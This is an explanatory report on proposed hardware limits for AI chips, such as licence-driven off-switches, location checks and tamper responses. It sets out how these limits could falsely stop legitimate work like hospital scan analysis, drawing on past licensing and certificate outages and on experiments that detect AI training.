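# Appeals and overrides when hardware limits on AI chips stop legitimate computing

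## What are hardware limits on AI compute, and do any exist today?

A hardware limit is a mechanism in a computer chip or its firmware that can slow, restrict or stop the chip's computing under set conditions. Researchers have proposed such limits for the specialised chips that train and run AI models, because the largest models need thousands of these chips, which only a few companies can make. An authority (a national regulator, a group of states or a treaty body) could enforce a rule about AI through the chips, even in a data centre that its inspectors cannot visit. But the same chips do much ordinary work, such as climate simulation, commercial services and the analysis of medical scans, and a limit can stop that work too.

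Radiologists at a hypothetical hospital read CT scans with software that runs on 64 AI chips. Every week, each chip needs a new operating licence, a digitally signed message from the authority. One weekend, a fault in the hospital's network delays the renewals. On Monday morning the old licences expire, all 64 chips stop, and the radiologists go back to reading every scan without the software. The hospital has broken no rule, and nobody at the authority decided to stop the chips.

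This is a false trigger, which means a hardware limit has acted on work that the rules allow, whether through a fault, a missing message or a wrong classification. Chips can also stop for other reasons that look the same from the radiology department. Suppose the rules cap the computing that one organisation may use to train a model, and the hospital's research group goes over the cap while training a cancer detector. The limit has then worked correctly. The hospital may think the cap is foolish, and it may be right, but its complaint is with the people who wrote the rule. Or suppose the authority withholds the licence on purpose because of a dispute with the hospital's government. Nothing has malfunctioned in this case either, and the hospital needs a way to challenge the authority's decision.

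The boundary is not always clear. If an official mistakes the hospital for another customer and refuses to renew its licence, the refusal is deliberate but still counts as a false trigger, because the rules entitled the hospital to the licence. Examining the stopped chip does little to distinguish these cases, because it behaves the same way in all of them. People have to work out what happened, which delays the hospital's scans.

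### The main kinds of limit

Proposals differ in what triggers the limit and what then happens to the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the published designs from an engineer's point of view. Five kinds of design are relevant to false triggers.

An operating licence lets a chip compute for a set time or a set amount of work. When the licence lapses, the chip halts in some designs and only slows down in others. Ansari describes offline licensing, a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a current licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. For a hospital, that would be close to a halt, because a scan that took ten seconds to analyse would take almost seventeen minutes if the software slowed in proportion.

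A cap on total operations counts a chip's arithmetic and halts the chip once the count reaches a threshold. Unlike a licence, a cap needs no outside message at the moment it acts, because the chip's own work uses up the allowance. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has some of the counting hardware, with counters for floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps usually used to measure AI training), memory accesses and power draw. However, engineers designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a limit because an owner can reach them through the firmware.

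A location check estimates where a chip is. In the version closest to use, a server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is no more than about 150 kilometres away. Network delays can only make the chip look further away than it is. The check becomes a hardware limit only if designers add a mechanism that restricts the chip based on the result. Ansari reports one example, "region locking", from work by the researchers Brass and Aarne, in which a chip loses functions if nobody can verify its location.

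A limit on cluster size restricts the connections between chips but leaves each chip running. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. One proposal would let chips communicate quickly inside an approved group, called a pod, and hold traffic outside the pod below one gigabyte per second. A hospital whose software fits inside one pod might not notice the limit, but a climate simulation spread across several pods could slow badly. Ansari found no quantitative study of which bandwidth threshold would block the largest training runs while still permitting legitimate scientific computing.

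Tamper responses disable a device when it detects an attempt to open or alter it. The device might erase the cryptographic secrets it needs to work, or blow microscopic fuses inside the chip. A blown fuse is permanent, so if the sensor was wrong, no later message from the authority can restore the chip.

### One licence cycle, step by step

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the most detailed design for a licence-driven off-switch, which remains a proposal on paper. The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

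Every block runs the same cycle independently:

1. The chip powers on. The block's usage allowance, a counter of the computing that remains before it needs another licence, starts at zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, which is a random number for a single use. In Petrie's main design it is 128 bits long.
3. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks, about 10 kilobytes of data, and sends them to the authority, probably by way of the chip's owner.
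4. The authority signs the nonces with a private key that it keeps off the chip. The signed reply is the licence.
5. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit, and checks that the licence fits the nonce it sent. If so, the allowance rises by a specified amount.
6. Each operation that the block permits lowers the allowance by one.
7. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the function it controls, and that function stays off until a new licence arrives.

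The nonce stops an owner from reusing one valid licence indefinitely. Each licence works only with the nonce that the authority signed, and Petrie estimates the chance of a new nonce matching any of some 36 trillion earlier licences at about 10⁻²⁵. With public-key signatures, the chip holds only the key that checks licences, not the key that creates them, so a thief who takes the chip apart can't extract the means to make new ones.

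The countdown is measured in operations, not hours. If a block controls a function that runs, say, a billion times a second, a day of continuous work needs an allowance of 86,400 × 10⁹, or about 8.6 × 10¹³. The same allowance would last two days on a chip that sat idle half the time. A restart erases any remaining allowance because the counter resets to zero at power-on. After a power cut, the hospital would have to reach the authority again before its chips could do any work.

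Petrie spreads the switch over thousands of blocks so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. The design's stated aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. But the blocks are part of each chip, so every owner would depend on the same licences, including a hospital with only 64 chips.

### Why silence stops the chip

Petrie makes each block a deadman's switch, so the chip works only while permission keeps arriving. If someone unplugs the network, the chip stops once its allowance runs out. A chip that ran until it received a stop signal would spare the hospital any harm from a cut cable, but a smuggler could keep it running by unplugging the network. Petrie rejects this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

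A security block halts whenever its licence is missing, whatever the reason. The chip may be in a smuggler's warehouse, the authority's server may be down, or a digger may have cut a hospital's fibre line. This causes trouble for legitimate users because any fault along the path between the authority and the chip can prevent a licence from arriving.

Petrie lists blocking legitimate use among the things that the system must prevent. To keep chips running if the network is cut, the paper proposes licences that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. Destruction of the authority's signing keys would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie calls for several backups in different places. Petrie also acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop permitted work, but expects the testing methods that chip designers already use to contain that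 risk. How an authority decides whom to license is outside the paper's scope, and the design includes no office where an owner could appeal a failed renewal.

Petrie's blocks test only for a valid licence and have no information about the job the chip is running. Petrie and several colleagues also developed a proposal called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out. As Ansari describes it, this "guarantee processor" could count operations, record which data went into a training run, enforce time-limited licences and produce evidence that a forbidden computation did not take place. Some actions might need the approval of all, or a majority, of a set group of governments. If somebody broke into the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets and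 might blow its fuses. The proposers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's traffic through it would reduce performance. Examining the work could prevent some false triggers, because the device can apply a narrower rule than "no licence, no computing", but it could also cause others if the device misjudges the work.

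### How close these mechanisms are to use

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms, seven of them for enforcement, on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those rated "requires R&D" are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear route to a device.

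| Enforcement mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies denying access to customers | Currently deployable |
| Limits on connections between chips | Speculative in the chip itself; near-term for outside limits on cluster size |
| Off-switches embedded in hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable |
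| Licensing of large training runs | Currently deployable as a reporting duty; requires R&D if hardware enforces it |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable for monitoring and equipment restrictions; near-term for full production controls |

Every entry that governments or companies can use now relies on people and paperwork, such as a cloud company closing an account or an official refusing an export. Entries that rely on the chip itself for enforcement are rated "requires R&D" or lower. Remote disablement gets a second, lower rating because Ansari thinks the main objection to it is political. Many states would not accept chips that a foreign government could turn off.

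Ansari based these ratings on a review of published papers, not laboratory tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings are eight months old, though little in them could have changed by December. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take about four more years. A firmware version could come sooner. In earlier work, Petrie proposed one that uses security hardware chips already have, but accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it.

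### What exists in December 2026

Some components of hardware limits are already sold commercially. The H100 has cryptographic keys fused into it at manufacture, verifies the signature on its firmware when it starts, and can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity or firmware that others can check. Intel On Demand unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them, and Ansari notes that RAND's offline licensing resembles it. None of these features is a switch that lets a regulator stop an AI chip. NVIDIA declared in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers would exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

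Location verification is already in use. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. It has not given a start date. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that administers export controls. NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system uses server telemetry and communication delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks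 are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

In its passage on Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA describes no consequence for a failed check and doesn't mention slowing or stopping a chip. Since the results are for government audits, and NVIDIA also inspects customers' sites after shipment, a failure would most likely lead to a question from an auditor or a visit. This is an inference from the tool's purpose, not a published procedure. NVIDIA has announced only location verification, which is separate from disabling a chip. If the hypothetical hospital rented its chips from a neocloud abroad and a check failed in error, the provider would have to explain the failure, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the hospital's scans would stop.

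The US Congress may soon require verification by law. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The original text, in Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), included a duty to notify the government of credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. It also directed the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms later. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that these mechanisms could include degraded performance or a kill switch.

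A later version partly addresses that worry. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June 2026, would add the Act to the House's annual defence bill. Chips for export would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. Permitted mechanisms include on-site audits, attestations by a trusted company and timed signals to a server. A closing clause says that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

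Under this wording, the Act does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, but the Secretary might still be able to require one under some other power. A neighbouring clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement authority under export law. Supporters nonetheless read the wording as a ban, and *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The group's claims about the technology are better supported. Software that times a signal cannot alter a chip's performance, and a chip moved to another country would go on computing as before.

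Under the June text, Commerce's final rule could require companies to file a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. In the 2025 text, the duty to report began with credible information that something was wrong. Under the newer wording, a missing confirmation could be enough, much as it is in Petrie's design, but the result would be a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security while the chip kept working. The text also exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not apply to an American hospital.

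The Act has moved quickly since the summer. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that an effort was under way by July to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the defence bill. The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March, but in November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,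 2026) reported that his was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package. Congressional leaders had not yet released the package, and its clause on kill switches may differ from the June wording.

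## How can a hardware limit stop work that is allowed?

A network fault stopped the chips in the hospital example, but a hardware limit can also stop allowed work for other reasons. A meter or sensor inside the chip may fail, a location check may give the wrong result, a detector may misclassify allowed work as forbidden, or someone may cause a shutdown on purpose. The cause matters because some stops end as soon as a message arrives, while others destroy the chip.

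No regulator can yet stop an AI chip in any of these ways, so most of the failures below are inferred from published designs. The evidence from working systems comes from security hardware already on sale and two outages, in 2007 and 2018, in products that needed a valid digital credential.

### The licence does not arrive

How soon a network failure stops a chip depends partly on whether the chip can store spare licences. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, described a firmware version of the off-switch that lets an owner load several licences in advance. When one runs out, the chip checks its memory for another, so it can keep working through a weekend without a network if the next licence is already there. In Petrie's 2025 design, each licence is made for a random number that a security block has just generated, so an owner could top up the chip's allowance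 early but could not store a licence for later.

Spare licences would also help an owner keep computing after the authority had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie therefore suggests that the authority could demand an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. The more strictly the authority enforces this, the shorter the outage an honest owner can survive.

In the firmware design, the operator of a stopped chip would see an error message about the missing licence. A failure in the 2025 design could be harder to diagnose because each of a chip's thousands of blocks needs its own licence. If a few licences went missing, most of the chip would run while a few functions stopped. Petrie notes that a chip with any broken part produces faulty computations. The hospital's technician might see crashed jobs or wrong results and blame the software first, and a wrong result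 could be worse for a radiologist than none.

A licence can also arrive and still not work. In the firmware design, the chip checks that the licence carries its own device ID, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the authority's public key. These checks prevent fraud, but they can also stop a chip because of a clerical mistake. If the hospital replaces a broken chip and the authority's list still has the old device ID, the new chip will receive licences for the old one. If a technician loads licence 8 before licence 7, licence 7 will never work, because its number is now too low. The authority can fix both mistakes with a corrected licence, once somebody notices them.

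Some designs require up-to-date firmware as well as a licence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, proposes a security module that would block a chip lacking either. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give the example of a flexHEG whose guarantee processor blocks the chip unless the owner installs an update every three months. A hospital that delays updates until it has tested them with its scanning software could lose the use of its chips until it installs the update, even if its licence is valid.

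Losing every copy of the authority's signing keys would permanently disable chips with the 2025 design, whose circuits hold a fixed public key. Chips with the firmware design might recover, because the manufacturer could in principle sign a firmware update that replaces the public key.

### A power cut erases the allowance

Petrie's firmware design, like the 2025 one, loses the remaining usage allowance when the power goes off. The example licence in the 2024 paper permits 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. On a chip that runs at 1.65 billion cycles a second, the licence lasts almost exactly a week. If the power fails after two days, the hospital loses five days of computing that the authority had already approved.

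Petrie accepts this loss for the sake of security. To keep the balance through a power cut, the chip would have to store it in memory that survives without power. An owner who could alter that memory could restore an old balance repeatedly, so the memory would need protection from outside changes, and not every chip has that protection.

When the power returns, a chip with the firmware design can start immediately on a spare licence, while a working chip with security blocks has to wait for a new one. That wait could be longer after a storm, which may well cut the network as well as the power.

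Spare licences are also limited, because a chip has to keep a permanent record of the licences it has used to prevent reuse. Petrie's more secure option is to keep this record in eFuse memory, made of microscopic fuses that the chip can blow only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits there. If each licence took one bit, a chip with 100 free bits could accept 100 licences in its lifetime. That is less than two years of weekly renewals, and every power cut would use up an extra licence. Petrie proposes issuing larger licences less often, but each power cut would then waste more computing.

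### Faults inside the chip

A chip that limits its own work has to measure it, and the meter can fail. An owner might interfere with the meter to hide usage, so Petrie's 2024 paper suggests taking several readings and checking that they agree. A failed check has to trigger something destructive, such as discarding the rest of the current licence, or an attacker could keep trying until an attempt succeeded. But the check can't distinguish sabotage from a worn-out component, so an honest owner with a faulty meter faces the same penalty as one who tampers with it.

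A new licence may not solve the problem either. If the meter on one of the hospital's chips fails the check every few hours, the chip will discard the new licence too. The technician would notice that this chip uses up licences much faster than the other 63, which is a good clue to a hardware fault. Officials at the authority would see a customer who keeps asking for more licences than it should need, and might reasonably suspect tampering. The hospital would probably have to repair or replace the chip.

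The 2025 design has a similar weakness. Attackers sometimes use a sudden change in voltage to make a chip skip a security check, so Petrie suggests circuits that detect such changes and reset the allowance. An ordinary disturbance in the power supply might also trigger these circuits.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority if their results differ. They warn, however, that extra processors may make it easier to sabotage a chip by compromising just one of them.

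When a rule depends on the date, as with the three-monthly update, a clock that runs fast could make a valid licence look expired. Existing security hardware has a mild version of this problem. According to Thales' *Security in Operation*, the owner of one of the company's hardware security modules (devices that store and use cryptographic keys) must set the time again after a battery failure before using it. Petrie's designs avoid the problem by counting cycles or operations instead of relying on the date.

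Tamper sensors can cause the most serious errors. Petrie and Aarne describe a mesh of conductors around the chip whose electrical properties change if somebody breaks through it, along with sensors for radiation, voltage, lasers and temperature. Some AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a failed cooling system could conceivably look like an attack. They also suggest letting each sensor trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker can't defeat the system at a single point, but this would also let one faulty sensor disable a chip that nobody has tampered with.

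The strictest limits respond by physically destroying the chip. A capacitor might send a damaging voltage through it, or the chip might permanently alter thousands of tiny links in its own circuits. No appeal can reverse this, so the most the hospital could win is a replacement.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, which protects owners from attackers who want to destroy their chips. The separation presumably also prevents anyone from cancelling a false alarm remotely.

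Some devices already on sale work this way. IBM's 4769 is a card that handles cryptographic keys. In its installation manual, IBM (2021) warns that if "tampering or accident" sets off a sensor, the card erases the key it needs to operate and becomes permanently inoperable. Loss of battery power has the same effect. IBM also tells owners to store the card between 1 and 60 °C to protect the key.

Thales' Luna network modules are more forgiving. An opened case or an extreme temperature normally locks the device but leaves its contents intact, according to Thales' *Tamper Events*. A security officer reads the record of the event, fixes the cause, clears the alarm and restarts the device. Mild temperature problems produce only a warning. A dead battery, however, still wipes the device's set-up, which the owner must then restore from a backup. The first sign of trouble may be a generic connection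 failure, because the device has to restart before it can report what happened.

Thales can let the customer's own officer clear the alarm because the device protects the customer from outsiders. With an AI chip, the customer may be the one breaking in, so the authority would have to clear the alarm, probably after an inspection. That would be safe only if an attacker couldn't use the wait to finish breaking in. Petrie and Aarne think a simpler enclosure is enough where the aim is only to verify past work. It would show signs of tampering without disabling anything, so an inspector could ask about a damaged seal while the chip kept running.

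Infrequent false positives are one of Petrie and Aarne's design goals, not a test result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even rare false alerts could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips.

### The location check gives the wrong answer

A chip can fail a location check without moving. The check uses a server, called a landmark, to time the chip's replies. Suppose the hospital is 300 kilometres from the nearest landmark and the rule requires proof that its chips are within 600 kilometres. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip along a direct cable takes about 3 milliseconds. The check has to allow for the fastest possible signal, which travels 300 kilometres per millisecond. A 3-millisecond reply therefore proves that the chips are within 450 kilometres,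 and the hospital passes.

Then a cable breaks, and the internet provider sends the traffic along 450 kilometres of fibre instead. The round trip now takes 4.5 milliseconds, which proves only that the chips are within 675 kilometres, so they fail the location check.

How to treat a slow reply that can't rule out a forbidden location is a policy choice. O'Gara and colleagues note that regulators could assume the chip is in the forbidden location. This stops a smuggler from using delays to conceal where a chip is, but it also makes a congested connection look like a violation. In the flexHEG proposal, a chip that can't confirm it is in an allowed location could enter a restricted mode. The technician would probably see all 64 chips restricted at about the same time, with other traffic on the same connection slow as well. Timings from several landmarks and a record of the network route could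 reveal the detour, and a successful check would restore the chips to normal operation.

The fault may be in the landmark, which might be offline or have a clock error that distorts every measurement it makes. O'Gara and colleagues cite a protocol that still works when a certain percentage of landmarks are compromised. This doesn't help a data centre that keeps its chips off the internet for security, because those chips can't reply over the internet. O'Gara and colleagues list reducing false positives among the open research questions for location checks.

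After a lawful move, the authority's records may be wrong even though the chips' location was measured correctly. Suppose the hospital moves its chips to a clinic in another permitted country with the necessary approvals, but an official forgets to update the register. More precise timing would only strengthen the case against the hospital, because it would confirm that the chips are not at their registered location. Shipping papers, the export approval or a site visit would settle the matter, and the authority could restore the chips by correcting the entry.

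### Allowed work resembles forbidden work

A flexHEG might confuse one job with another, which Petrie's licence designs can't do because they don't examine jobs. In one option that Petrie and Aarne consider, the guarantee processor infers the kind of work under way from features such as power use, memory use and the traffic between chips. A large climate simulation also keeps many chips busy and in constant communication, so it might resemble a training run. Petrie and Aarne accept that this method could produce false positives, because it relies on typical patterns and not on a program's exact logic. The number would depend on how designers tuned it.

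An exact count can mislead too. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to add up all the operations that might have contributed to a result. In their sketch, each chip keeps a total of everything it has done since it started up, not just the current job. It attaches that total, along with any it has received from other chips, to the data it sends. Say the cap is 100 units of computing, and the hospital's researchers run two unrelated jobs of 60 units each on the same chips. Without a restart in between, the second result would carry a total of 120 and appear to break the cap. A restart would fix the count, but it would also erase the chips' allowance if they used one of Petrie's licence schemes.

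The same scheme has to restrict data from outside, because a cheat could disguise the results of an earlier training run as fresh data. Small amounts could enter freely, but an auditor might have to vouch for larger amounts, or the system might delay them, possibly for months. This could hold up a hospital that wanted to train a model on a large archive of new scans, even though its project was allowed.

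When a detector flags an allowed job, the operator would probably see that job stop while others continued, which would help distinguish a false alarm from a missing licence. The chip is undamaged, and the authority could restore the work by approving the job or correcting the detector. Proving that the job was allowed is hard because the owner may not want to reveal the work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the owner could build a small, harmless job that sets off the same false alarm. The hospital could do this with invented scans and keep its patients' records private. Such a test would prove that the detector makes mistakes, but not that the original job was allowed.

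Designers could avoid the guesswork by making developers use a programming framework that offers only permitted operations. Petrie and Aarne argue that this would prevent false positives. But developers would have to adapt their programs to the framework, and some allowed work might not fit. They would then discover the problem while writing the program instead of while running it.

### Someone causes the stop on purpose

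An attacker could also cause many of these failures deliberately, by blocking the path to the authority, interfering with a landmark or misusing the authority's own systems. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the power to restrict chips would make a monitoring agency a target for people who want to disrupt legitimate work.

Insiders are also a risk, and Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever controls the landmarks could shut down a particular chip by ignoring its requests. They suggest that chips could hide their identity when they contact a landmark, and could accept landmarks run by several states. They concede that an authority might respond by ignoring anonymous requests. For changes to a flexHEG's rules, Petrie and Aarne propose k-of-n approval, in which any k of n named key holders must sign. This prevents one key holder from imposing a restriction alone, but risks deadlock.

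A deliberate stop may look exactly like an accident to the operator, so investigators would need records from outside the hospital. If the authority's system issued a harmful instruction, the signature would identify the key that signed it but not the person who used the key, though access logs might. Reports from other owners would also help, since an attack on the authority would probably stop chips in many places. A chip could resume work once a delayed licence arrived, but not if the attacker had destroyed it.

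### Two outages in comparable systems

Microsoft's Windows Genuine Advantage programme checked over the internet whether copies of Windows were legitimate. On 24 August 2007, staff accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers, which began to reject valid copies. The fault lasted about 20 hours and affected fewer than 12,000 systems worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Update on validation issues*. Users lost some visual effects and part of their protection against malicious software, and saw a message that their copy was "not genuine". They could restore everything by running the check again on Microsoft's website.

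Microsoft had prepared for a server failure by having Windows pass the check automatically if it couldn't reach the servers. According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, this safeguard did nothing because the servers were running but returning wrong results. Staff reversed the change in under half an hour and expected this to repair validation. It repaired a related service but not validation, and they lacked the monitoring to notice.

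A software consultant in Germany, commenting on Microsoft's explanation, wrote that he had accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his licence key. He then spent two hours seeking help from people who knew nothing about the fault. If a hospital were told that its chips were unlicensed, it might also start by investigating its own staff.

A faulty licence server for AI chips could reject valid requests in the same way. The chips would stop more gradually, because in Petrie's designs a chip that is refused a new licence keeps its existing allowance. If chips renewed weekly licences only on expiry, and the expiry times were spread evenly over the week, a 20-hour fault would stop about one chip in eight. If all the licences expired on Monday morning, a fault at that time would stop every chip. The consequences would also be worse than in 2007, because chips would halt under Petrie's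 designs, whereas the computers affected then kept working with fewer features.

An expired certificate caused a much larger failure in December 2018. A certificate is a digital credential with an end date, and the equipment maker Ericsson had written one into software that mobile networks used to manage customers' connections. It expired at 4:30 in the morning on 6 December, and the British operator O2 lost its data services. *O2 network outage* (2019), an investigation report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, says the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. Engineers took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network.

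The same software failed in 11 countries at once. In Japan, the operator SoftBank lost its 4G service for almost four and a half hours, and The Japan Times (2018) reported that people couldn't make emergency calls. The software had been running for nine months, according to SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018). Ofcom found that O2 had tested its suppliers' software properly, but that the tests were not designed to find this kind of error. Ofcom also found that O2 had never been aware of Ericsson's certificate as a risk.

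An AI chip's firmware could also contain a forgotten expiry date. An expired certificate could stop all the chips at once, however much allowance they had left. A 23-hour outage of the authority's server, by contrast, would do little harm to chips with several days of allowance left.

The repair might also be harder. SoftBank recovered by reverting to an older version of the software. Petrie's firmware design prevents this so that owners can't escape the limit by installing firmware that predates it. The manufacturer would have to sign a new release, perhaps containing the old code under a higher version number, and owners would have to install it on every chip. Neither outage destroyed any hardware, so they offer little guidance on false tamper responses.

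### Tracing a stop to its cause

The table lists the records an investigator would need in each case and shows whether the same chip could work again. The entries are inferences from the designs and products above, because nobody has tested such an investigation on AI chips.

| Cause of the stop | Evidence that would reveal it | Can the same chip work again? |
|---|---|---|
| Network or licence server fails | Network logs; the authority's record of requests and replies | Yes, when a licence arrives |
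| Clerical error in a licence | Comparison of the licence with the chip's device ID and last licence number | Yes, with a corrected licence |
| Missed firmware update | The chip's firmware version and the update deadline | Yes, after the update |
| Power cut erases the allowance | Power records; the time of the chip's last restart | Yes, with a spare or new licence |
| Authority loses all its signing keys | The authority's own records; no chip can obtain a new licence | Perhaps, if the public key is in firmware; no, if it is in the circuit |
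| Faulty meter or clock | Conflicting readings; one chip that uses up licences faster than its neighbours | Yes, but the stop may recur until somebody repairs the fault |
| False tamper alarm that only locks the chip | The chip's tamper log; temperature and voltage records | Yes, when an authorised person clears the alarm |
| False tamper alarm that destroys circuits or essential keys | Physical inspection; temperature and voltage records | No |
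| Network delay or landmark fault | Repeated timings from several landmarks; records of the network route | Yes, after a successful check |
| Lawful move missing from the register | Shipping papers, export approval or a site visit | Yes, when the authority corrects the register |
| Allowed work mistaken for forbidden work | Job logs; a harmless test job that sets off the same alarm | Yes, when the authority approves the job or corrects the detector |
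| Deliberate shutdown | Signatures on instructions; access logs; reports from other owners | Depends on whether the attacker blocked a message or damaged the chip |

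## How often would false triggers happen?

No hardware limit that can stop an AI chip is in use, so nobody has been able to count how many allowed jobs one would stop. The best evidence comes from experiments that try to detect AI training from a chip's power use and similar signals, several of which were published between June and November 2026. The experiments measured how often a detector misjudges a chip's work, not how often missing licences, broken sensors or other faults would cause a false trigger. The researchers also didn't connect their detectors to anything that could stop a chip, so they counted false flags, which become false triggers only if a limit acts on them.

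The false-positive rate of such a detector is the share of allowed jobs that it flags. Its recall is the share of forbidden jobs that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged jobs that are forbidden. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 allowed jobs and 100 forbidden ones, and flags 20 of the allowed jobs and 90 of the forbidden ones. Its false-positive rate is 2%, its recall is 90%, and its precision is 90 out of 110, or about 82%.

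Precision depends on how common forbidden jobs are. If the same detector checked 1,000 allowed jobs and only one forbidden job, it would still flag about 20 of the allowed ones, and its precision would drop to about 4%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be even more misleading. If one job in 1,000 is forbidden, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

### Error rates for a single check

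In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine signals once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, from counters that NVIDIA chips already have. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics chip to the newest data-centre hardware. Of these, 867 were AI training and 352 were inference, which means using a finished model, as the hospital does when it analyses a scan. The other 185 included video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and scientific computing.

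They then built a classifier that decides from 30 seconds of readings whether a chip is training a model. On runs held out of its training data, it was 98.2% accurate. It caught 98.9% of the windows that showed training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. These rates are per 30-second window, not per job, so a long job gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake.

Only 65 of the runs were scientific work, such as simulations of many bodies moving under gravity, and Rahman and Tajdari give no separate error rate for them. Even if the classifier had judged all 65 correctly, the true error rate for scientific jobs could still be as high as 4.5%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, so the limit could be higher if some of them repeated the same program. The experiments also used at most eight chips at once, so they provide no usable estimate for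 jobs such as large climate simulations, which may need hundreds.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines the electricity supply of a whole data centre. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, repeating the cycle about once a second. The building's power use rises and falls with this cycle, so a meter on the incoming cable could detect it without access to the chips. The researchers wrote a program that follows the cycle even as its speed drifts.

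The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, so they tested the program on simulated power data. The program detected at least 96% of large training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers chose that rate by setting the alarm threshold so that one in 100 five-minute observations would exceed it when no large training run was under way. The rate therefore applies to each observation, not to a job or a day.

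In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-positive rates for power-based detection of training. The October study has since reported some, but only for simulated power. Ansari also warned that power use alone can't distinguish training from a climate or molecular simulation, and the new results do not remove that concern.

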